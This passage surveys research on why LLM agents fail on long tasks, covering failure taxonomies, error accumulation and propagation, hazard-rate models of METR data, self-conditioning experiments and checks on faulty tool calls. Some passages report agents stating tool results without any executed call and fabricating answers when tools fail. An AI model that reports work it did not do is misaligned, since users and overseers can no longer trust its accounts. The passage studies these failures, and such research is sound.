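*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, by Wang, Bai and colleagues, presents HORIZON, a benchmark and a classification of failures into seven categories: environment, instruction, false assumption, planning error, catastrophic forgetting (ignoring an earlier constraint), history error accumulation and memory limitation. The categories may overlap. For example, an agent that forgets a constraint, makes a false assumption as a result and then builds on the mistake would receive all three labels.

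Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs and reached a κ of 0.61. A language model judge then agreed with one human annotator at κ = 0.84, also on 40 runs. The higher figure shows that the judge reproduced one person's labels well, not that it is more reliable than people. The lower figure suggests that another expert would have labelled a fair number of runs differently.

The judge labelled the 1,995 failures among 3,132 runs:

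| Environment | Failures | Planning error | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Database | 53 | 79.3% | False assumption 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | All others together 5.1% |

These shares cannot be compared with those of AgentRx, because the categories have different boundaries. HORIZON's planning errors include single actions with the wrong settings or faulty syntax, which AgentRx would count as invalid calls if the tool reported a format error. If an agent overlooks a failed command, the run belongs under "environment" in HORIZON and under misinterpreted output in AgentRx. The shares also depend on the test conditions. For example, the robot agent wrote its whole plan before the arms moved, so it had no observations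 to misread during execution.

The models also failed in different ways. Planning errors made up 64.9% of the GPT model's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of the GPT model's failures and 2.2% of Claude's. Environment errors accounted for 32.5% of Claude's failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues name the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, although one chart caption with the same totals names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

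The category "history error accumulation" covers early mistakes that distort later steps. It appears only in the operating-system tasks, at 0.1%, or about one run. Yet Wang, Bai and colleagues write that early planning errors often spread through later actions. The figure is probably so low because each failure was counted under only one category. The definitions allow several labels, but the published shares for each set of failures add up to 100%. An early planning error that spread would then be counted only as a planning error, and the statistics would not show that it spread.

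Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded the spread of an error separately from its kind. In 74 of their 95 runs (78%), the agents kept a faulty belief or piece of data and used it again. This figure and the 0.1% figure don't measure the same thing, because the studies used different agents and definitions, but so large a gap is hard to explain by those differences alone.

Asking annotators separate questions about a failure need not reduce their agreement. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, recording when a chain of errors began, what caused it and how it developed. Agreement between two annotators ranged from κ = 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. However, both annotators reviewed the same labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised their agreement.

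### Other schemes

MAST lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Cemri, Pan and colleagues derived them from 150 runs, with inter-annotator agreement of κ = 0.88, and released a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. A run can have several labels, but each applies to the whole run and doesn't show where the failure entered it. Wang, Wen and colleagues assigned an average of 2.9 MAST labels to each of their runs. The most common were disobeying the task specification (49 of 95 runs), missing or incomplete verification (44), incorrect verification (44), a mismatch between reasoning and action (43) and repeating steps (33). MAST has no counterpart to AgentRx's categories for invalid calls, unsupported requests, blocked access and failed connections.

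Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, describe AgentScope, which first converts a trajectory into a graph of reasoning steps and actions. It has ten categories in three groups:

- **Reasoning:** wrong context, insufficient context, overlooked context, and failure to follow instructions.
- **Control flow:** stopping too early, failing to stop, and repeating steps.
- **Action:** an action that contradicts the reasoning, a faulty invocation, and an execution failure.

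The software keeps several candidate errors, then chooses the one that best explains the bad outcome. That error may occur at a later step than AgentRx's critical error, which is the earliest unrecovered error.

To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues took successful runs and inserted errors that made them fail. They therefore knew the step and kind of error in each of the 303 resulting failures without relying on annotators' opinions. They spread the errors roughly evenly over the ten categories, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs naturally. It also can't be used to study why agents make these errors, because the researchers inserted them.

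*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, merges more than 60 named types of error from 27 papers into six clusters: tool calls, planning, decline over long tasks, coordination between agents, safety and security, and the validity of measurements. The clusters describe different things. Tool calls and planning concern the kind of error, decline over long tasks is a pattern that many kinds of error can produce, and invalid measurements may involve no error by the agent. Albayaydh and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that several of the papers arrived at similar distinctions independently, but they acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries elsewhere.

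Shah and colleagues gave each of 385 software faults in agent projects one label each for type, symptom and root cause, then looked for combinations that occurred together. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in software the project depended on (21.9%). These are mostly faults in the code around the model, but the same method would work for a model's own errors.

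Most of these frequency tables are also limited because they cover only failures. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) also labelled 500 successful debates between language models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. An annotating model that did not know the outcomes found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, while failures to correct an error occurred in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. A table of failures alone would not have shown that reasoning errors were just as common in successful debates.

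### Why the schemes have no category for rewards

AgentRx, HORIZON, MAST, AgentScope and the six clusters of Albayaydh and colleagues all lack a category for misspecified rewards. The closest entry in the record of Wang, Wen and colleagues is "model and compute", which covers the model's parameters, hardware and sampling. Only one of their 95 errors began there.

The gap is understandable, because a trajectory does not include the rewards that shaped the model months earlier. When the support agent opens order 1038 without comparing it with the complaint, the cause may be a training reward for short conversations, an instruction in the prompt to be brief, or an unlucky sample from an agent that normally compares the orders. An annotator who sees only the steps could see the same trajectory, word for word, in all three cases if the instruction to be brief has no other visible effect.

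A tendency is a probability, such as the chance that the agent skips the comparison in a given context. One run shows only whether the agent skipped it that time. A hundred runs would give a good estimate of the probability but wouldn't show what caused it. To attribute the tendency to the reward, we have to show that the probability would have been lower if the developers had trained the model with a different reward. This takes evidence about training, such as the scoring rule, the model's behaviour before and after training, or a second training run with the reward changed.

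Existing schemes sometimes include such an explanation but have no category for it. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a finding that models invent missing arguments for a tool call when they should ask the user. They cite the explanation that training to predict the next token favours a plausible value over a question. They file the finding under tool calls, which is correct for the kind of error, but the explanation concerns a tendency of the model.

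Labels on single runs are still useful for studying tendencies, because they identify which behaviour to count. Once annotators have found several runs in which the agent chose an order without checking it against the complaint, developers can measure how often this happens in versions of the model trained with different rewards.

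## Errors that accumulate and errors that breed errors

Errors accumulate on longer tasks because there are more chances to go wrong, so an agent can fail more often on them even if it is as accurate at step 100 as at step 1. An error can also propagate, making later errors more likely, either through the context, where the agent reads its own earlier output, or through the world, where the agent has changed a file or a record. In the late-order case, the wrong order number stays in the context and the mistaken refund stays in the shop's database.

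Making each step more reliable helps against both accumulation and propagation of errors, but removing errors from the context or restoring damaged files helps only against propagation. A developer therefore needs to know which is at work, and a falling success rate is not enough to tell. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes. On one of its tests, the scores of GPT-6 Astra, and of Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, dropped to about a fifth between the shortest tasks and those with 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped less in the Codex harness. Accumulation, propagation or harder steps in the longer tasks could each explain the decline.

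### A constant chance of error

The simplest model of accumulation assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error. The chance of success after t steps is then pᵗ, and the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success after 100 steps | Length with 50% success |
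|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 36.6% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a single-step test, but it makes the 50% length (the number of steps at which an agent succeeds half the time) ten times greater. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can hide progress on long ones.

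Real agents often break the assumption that every error is fatal. Suppose an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm. Its chance of success is then

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ᵗ

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step and repairs nine errors in ten has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, the same as an agent that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computed MD5, an algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that depended on one another. An agent with 99% accuracy and no repair would complete such a chain 14% of the time. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by sampling each basic operation several times and keeping the most common answer.

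The chance of error may also change during a run. Checking for this requires the hazard rate, the chance of failing at a given step among the runs that have not failed yet. Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that the share of surviving runs declines whether the hazard rate rises or stays constant.

Serval measured hazard rates in a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B had to number a record, copy its code in capitals, add two integers, and report whether the code had appeared before. The model answered without reasoning first, and its own answers stayed in the context. In 20 runs it made no numbering errors. Its hazard rate for errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

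That rise does not show that errors bred errors. Some codes came back after 150 or 300 steps, which could only happen late in the run, and the model often missed them. It missed codes that came back after 5 or 40 steps no more often in the second half of the run than in the first. The model also mistook new codes for old ones only once before step 200 but 39 times after it, possibly because it had seen so many codes by then. So later steps can be harder even if the agent has made no mistakes.

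The assumption of independence fails when tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that has completed 50 steps of a task is probably working on one of the easier tasks, so its next step is more likely to succeed than an average step. This effect has complicated the best-known attempt to fit the constant-rate model to real agents.

### The half-life hypothesis

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. It summarises an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

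Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

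In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time for the task, s sets the overall scale and k describes how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. This evidence led Ord to give up the assumption of a constant rate within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The value of k was about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people.

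The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. If an agent's 50% horizon is one hour, its success rate on two-hour tasks is 25% with a constant rate but 35% with k = 0.6, while its 99% horizon shrinks from 52 seconds to 3 seconds. These extrapolations depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord notes that METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

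Human time is also a poor stand-in for the number of steps an agent takes. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by a researcher with experience at METR, warns against treating the two as proportional. The mismatch alone could explain the falling rate. If the number of steps grew as the 0.6th power of human time, a constant chance of error per step would produce a k of 0.6. The essay adds that long tasks may need more judgement, more specialised knowledge or better management of time and resources. In that case, agents would fail on them for reasons unrelated to the number of steps.

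### How a mixture of tasks imitates improvement

Differences between tasks can also make the hazard rate appear to fall. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 0.1% per step on half of its tasks and 5% per step on the other half, and neither rate ever changes. At the first step, the pooled rate is the average, 2.55%. After 50 steps, 95% of the runs on easy tasks have survived but only 8% of those on hard tasks. The survivors are mostly runs on easy tasks, and their pooled rate is

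(0.951 × 0.1% + 0.077 × 5%) / (0.951 + 0.077) ≈ 0.47%

The rate has fallen by more than 80%, but the agent has not become more reliable on any task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ in overall difficulty, a Weibull success curve with k = 0.6 across all tasks is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within each task. The hazard rate within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind would not show which, because all three can produce exactly the same curve.

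Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two 50-step runs of a task carry the same total risk as one 100-step run, so pass^2 at 50 steps should equal the single-run success rate at 100 steps. In the invented mixture, both are 45.5%. Pass^2 would be lower than the 100-step success rate if the hazard rate fell during a task, because two runs would go through the risky opening twice, and higher if the rate rose.

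Zhao applies this reasoning to published figures for METR's data. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run does. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter, and a falling rate would make it shorter still. Taken at face value, the figures imply a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rate rises during a task.

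This conclusion depends on the opening steps of a long task being as easy as those of a short one. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted a 24-step and a 48-step version of 100 chains, eight times each. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three more comparisons on new chains differed in the same direction. For another model, gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs with the first 48 steps correct was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to step 96.

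If METR's tasks resemble Zhao's chains in this respect, its data therefore cannot show how reliability changes within a task. Zhao's step-by-step scores show that the risk of error rose over the course of these chains. If the risk had been the same in both halves, each chain's chance of a perfect 48-step run would have been the square of its chance of getting the first 24 steps right. In the first experiment, the chance of a perfect run was on average 49.5 percentage points lower than that square.

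The long version made the early steps harder mainly because its input was longer. In a further experiment, the model scored 9.5 points lower on the early steps of long chains. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt lowered the score by 11.5 points, the request for more results lowered it by another 1.3, and an extra instruction used for the comparison raised it by 3.3. Mistakes on later steps could not have caused errors on earlier ones, so the drop is an effect of length rather than propagation.

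### The running-sum experiment

To test whether errors cause more errors, researchers have to vary the errors while holding the length constant. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to integers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without intermediate reasoning.

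They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. One wrong total therefore does not automatically make every later turn count as an error. If the correct total is 30 but the model has reported 40, and the next word is worth 7, 47 counts as a correct update.

Nearly all the models got the first addition right almost every time. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the conversation grew, so a constant p could not explain the result.

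The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, kept the conversation's length and format the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the longer context. Any further drop as the share of errors rises must come from the errors.

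Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial value even with a correct history, and it fell further with each increase in the share of errors in that history. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones. Larger models stayed more accurate over many turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the errors in it increased.

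Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from the way models learn to predict text. If a text contains many wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. The experiment shows that earlier errors make later ones more likely, but it does not test this explanation.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to pursue a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may have been less exposed to their past because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. An agent that needs its earlier results could not ignore them, so the finding may not apply to ordinary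 agent tasks.

Other remedies worked less reliably. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Instructions to recheck the total helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy later collapsed. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped considerably. This is easy to do in this task because the last total contains everything the model needs. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithms, found that separating the steps mattered more than shortening the context. Complete separation has a drawback, however, because a model needs to see some of the earlier work to correct errors in it.

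Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings. They searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. By their estimate, about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the difficulty that caused the first one is still there, rather than because it saw the first one.

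### Other evidence on errors in the context

A second experiment separated the effects of errors and length in a different task. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, had models translate DNA sequences letter by letter according to a fixed rule. The correct letter at each position depends only on the input, so a model could ignore its earlier mistakes without losing accuracy. The researchers introduced errors into the earlier letters or corrected existing ones, then had the model write the next letter again.

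Errors in the earlier output made the next letter less accurate, and corrections made it more accurate, though by less. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten letters. Accuracy also declined with length at any given share of errors, but 95% of that decline came by the 67th letter. After that, the correctness of the earlier output mattered much more than its length.

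An error can also persist because the agent copies it. In a follow-up to the bookkeeping experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own record numbers to a value ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in every run. The model added 1 correctly throughout, so its ability to count had not declined.

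Failed tool calls can have a similar effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that all six small models it tested became more likely to produce a call once that call and its error message were in the context. At temperature zero, the models repeated the failed call verbatim in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the increase came from having the call's text in the context. The models sometimes used the error message, but their tendency to copy the call was much stronger.

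Experiments on newer models show more mixed effects from an agent's earlier output. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took completed conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced all the model's replies before the last one with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final reply again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

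The edit to the conversation history raised the average score only from 0.550 to 0.577. It raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required tool calls but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks. It helped four of the models and harmed DeepSeek V3.2. On tasks with a pass or fail result, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened on a rerun with the original history. On 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, however, the edit improved scores by much more than such a rerun did.

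Li and colleagues removed correct and incorrect replies alike, so the small average effect does not contradict self-conditioning. The earlier replies probably contained useful work as well as errors, especially in programming, where a model can build on its own draft. Deleting an agent's whole history is therefore a poor general remedy, even if some of the errors in it do harm.

### Errors that spread through the world

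The running sum has no external environment for an error to damage. In a task with files or databases, correcting the context may leave the effects of an error in place. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn that such an edit pairs a correct history with a damaged environment, a combination that would not normally occur. Researchers have to change the state of the environment to measure how errors propagate through it.

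*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tests how an agent's earlier software repairs affect its later ones. It arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects in 100 chains, in which later repairs touch the same code as earlier ones. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked through the chains in three versions of one harness. In the repaired condition, each bug began from a repository that already contained the developers' official fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the inherited condition, the agent continued from its own earlier changes. It started a new conversation for each bug, so its earlier mistakes could affect it only through the files.

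The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs in repaired repositories and 36.5% in inherited ones. The success rate fell for every model in every version of the harness. The breakdown by position in the chain shows that the later bugs were not harder in themselves:

| Model | Repository | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Repaired | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| | Inherited | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
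| Claude Opus 4.7 | Repaired | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| | Inherited | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

The two conditions are identical for the first bug, so their results differ only by chance. A gap appears at the second bug and widens at the third. If errors only accumulated, this would not happen, because the success rate on each bug would not depend on who had fixed the earlier ones.

In a third condition, the agent inherited both its changes and its earlier conversation. The average was almost the same, at 36.9%. GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8% with the conversation, but the other models did not improve. Most of the damage therefore came from the changed files, and having the earlier conversation seldom helped an agent undo it.

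When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single file, the earlier repair had usually changed too little. It had changed too much in only about one case in ten. In one chain, the official fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test then failed, even though the agent had correctly changed the file involved in the later bug.

Such an omission may not always be an error. The agent may have done everything the bug report asked, while the later test relied on a reorganisation of the code that the report never mentioned. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later failures arise this way, though they believe the share is small.

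The way they selected the chains probably also made the gap larger than it would be for a random sample of bugs. They kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs in repaired repositories, which removed many bugs that would have gone unfixed in both conditions.

Jin and colleagues attribute 318 of 663 later failures (48%) to the inherited changes, because the agent fixed the same bug when it worked in a repaired repository. This count is less reliable than the difference in averages. Results vary from run to run even with identical files, so some of the 318 failures would have met this test by chance.

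### Why agents leave their own errors standing

An error in the context would do less harm if the agent detected it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether how often a model rejects a false claim depends on where the claim appears. They inserted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and selected tasks in which the model did not correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to check its work. In some conditions, they also added an exact copy of the statement as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the agent's memory.

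Models named and rejected a wrong claim in their own reasoning far more often when it also appeared to come from outside that reasoning. In ten of 12 combinations of model and subject, the best outside label produced a statistically significant increase in the rate, of 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 16.7% of wrong mathematics statements when they appeared only in its own reasoning, and 70.0% when they also appeared as a memory entry. A second copy within the reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone did not explain the increase.

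Final-answer accuracy hardly changed. The models often reached the correct result without mentioning the earlier mistake, so the label affected whether they pointed out an error more than whether they could solve the problem. An unmentioned error can still cause trouble in an agent, because it stays in the context, where later steps can use it.

Chen and colleagues also planted false claims in tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved. The model adopted the false claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was planted in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source, such as a memory entry. Telling the model to treat the memory as true raised the rate for memory entries from 3.3% to 70%.

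Each setting had only 30 tasks, and most of the models date from 2024 or 2025. Some reasoning models had little room to improve because they already rejected most of the wrong statements in their own reasoning. gpt-oss-20B rejected 76.7% of them, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them in a small test. These results and the Qwen3 results in the running-sum experiment suggest that models trained to reason are less likely to build on their own mistakes, at least in arithmetic.

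### The imitation-learning bound

A well-known result about errors that breed errors comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total loss from a learner's errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose the learner has a chance of at most ε of departing from the expert at each step, as long as it is in situations that the expert also encounters. One departure may take it into a situation that never occurred in its training. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. An error at the first step of a T-step task spoils T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

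ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

With ε at 0.1%, this comes to about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the total. If the learner always recovered after one wrong step, the expected totals would be at most 0.1 and 0.2.

The quadratic bound applies to the number of wrong steps, not to the share of failed runs. The chance of making at least one error is at most εT, which is 10% for 100 steps and 20% for 200 when ε is 0.1%. On a benchmark where any error means failure, errors after the first don't change the result. The quadratic bound matters for tasks that give partial credit or where each further error adds to the damage.

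It also describes a worst case that better training can avoid. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, a method in which the learner acts, an expert labels the right action in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those labels. The total penalty for errors then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, provided that it is possible to recover from a single error with a limited penalty. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that even plain copying need not require more data for longer tasks. Their result holds if the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range, the set of behaviours to learn from is not too complex, and training uses the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models.

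Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains an agent on situations that its own actions have produced. These include the aftermath of its mistakes, which flawless expert runs would never contain. The agent can learn to recover in this way only if some of its training runs go wrong but can still be rescued, and if rescuing them earns a higher reward.

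## Faulty tool calls

An agent can damage a database only through its tool calls, so developers investigating a failed run often start with them. A tool call is faulty if it differs from the call the task required at that point. The agent may omit the call, choose the wrong tool, fill in the wrong arguments or act at the wrong time. A correct call can also fail because the tool breaks. This is not the agent's mistake, but it can leave the same gap in the database, so developers have to check for it too.

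| Form | Example in the late-order case |
|---|---|
| Needed call never made | The agent writes that the money is on its way but never calls the refund tool |
| Wrong tool | It reads the order again when it needs the delivery record, and never learns the delivery date |
| Broken format | It enters "sixteen euros" where the refund tool requires a number |
| Valid but wrong argument | It refunds €88, the full price with shipping, when the policy allows €16 |
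| Too early or repeated | It pays before the customer has agreed, or pays twice |
| Correct call, broken tool | The refund service times out |

ToolScan, a 2024 classification that Albayaydh and colleagues summarise, lists seven types of error: missing calls, repeated calls, invented tool names, invalid formatting, and arguments with wrong names, types or values. It has no entry for a call made too early or for a tool that breaks.

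### The agent, the tool and the harness

To find out whether a tool was at fault, a developer can send it the same call by hand, on a copy of the database, and compare the response with the tool's documentation. If the call follows the documentation and the tool still returns an error or a wrong result, the tool is at fault, and the agent is responsible only for what it did next. If the call works this time, the tool may still have been temporarily down during the original run.

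The harness can also cause errors that look like the agent's. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The prompt named the tools but not their arguments, so the models had to guess, and some wrote "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". The harness also ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same output contained an unexecuted tool call. Largely for this reason, agents reported tool results without any executed call in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

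*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness did not execute. If a call is missing from the log, the developer should therefore read the model's raw output before concluding that the model never attempted it.

A strict harness can reject a call even when the intended action is clear. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compared two ways of scoring the same runs. The first rejected malformed calls, and the second executed the intended action. In a version that merged the tools into one, the second method raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 percentage points. But in another version, Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points better when the harness rejected the call and let the model try again.

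### Which checks catch which faults

Format validation compares a call with the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments. The validator in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) checks that every mandatory argument is present, has the right type and, if the schema lists permitted values, uses one of them. *Gecko* (2026) also checks that the tool exists and rejects unknown arguments. These checks take little compute and stop a malformed call before it reaches the tool.

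The validator misses arguments that are valid but wrong because it checks the call only against the schema. If the schema defines an order number as a string of four digits, 1041 and 1038 both pass, whichever order the customer complained about. Checking that order 1038 exists would not help, because it does exist and belongs to the right customer. *Gecko* gives the example of a tool that needs a stock symbol such as AAPL but accepts "Apple Inc.", since both are text. A second language model, which read the tool's description and the user's task, caught 60 to 70% of such errors.

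Wrong values may also be more common than wrong formats. *Agent Seer* (2026) examined tool calls that a model had written for test scenarios. Among 360 scenarios with faulty arguments, the main fault was a wrong value in 223, a wrong format in 35 and a wrong type in 31. These calls did not come from agent runs, but the pattern fits AgentRx, where almost none of the critical errors were invalid calls. Rabanser and colleagues also found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench.

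Gurram measured the harm one such value does. After a model wrote its first call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, and executed the call. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rise was 44.7 percentage points in the runs where no call failed validation, but that comparison is less reliable because it selects runs by what happened after the change. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

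Rules that check a call against earlier observations can catch many of these errors. One rule might require the refund to equal the shipping fee plus 10% of the price of the goods, using the figures from the order and the policy. Another might require the order number to match the one in the complaint. A rule that only required the number to have appeared in some earlier observation would wrongly accept 1038, which is next to 1041 in the order list.

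In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) used rules of this kind to check final answers. Their program rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output, and it recalculates totals and averages from the retrieved data. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was invented. Its 118 rejections included 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones. The newer checks, together with a stronger model that supervised the agent's steps, raised the share of correct results when tools failed from 45.6% to 56.3%.

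Comparing the database's final state with the required state catches any wrong or missing change, whatever caused it. This check needs a known correct result, so it is easier to use in testing than in live service. It can also miss timing errors, such as a refund issued before the customer agrees.

| Form | Format validation | Rules from earlier observations | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed call never made | No | Yes, if a rule requires the call | Yes, if the call would have changed a record |
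| Wrong tool | Only if the tool does not exist | Yes, if a rule names the right tool | Only if a record ends up wrong |
| Broken format | Yes | Not needed | Only if the agent never corrects the call |
| Valid but wrong argument | No | Yes, if the right value can be computed | Yes, if it changes a record |
| Too early or repeated | No | Yes | A second refund, but not an early one |
| Correct call, broken tool | No | Sometimes | Yes, if a change is missing or duplicated |

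### Calls that agents never make

An omitted call produces no error message and is easy to overlook in a long trajectory. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied one important case, the failure to ask a person for information, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. For example, an agent might have to count the "quick pit stops" in a database without a definition of "quick". The agent could get each missing fact by calling a tool named ask_human with a relevant question, but it usually had to explore the files or the database to discover that something was missing.

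The table gives each model's pass@3:

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, agent must ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

One missed fact was enough to fail a task. The models could solve most tasks once they had the facts, so most of the lost performance came from missing or poor questions.

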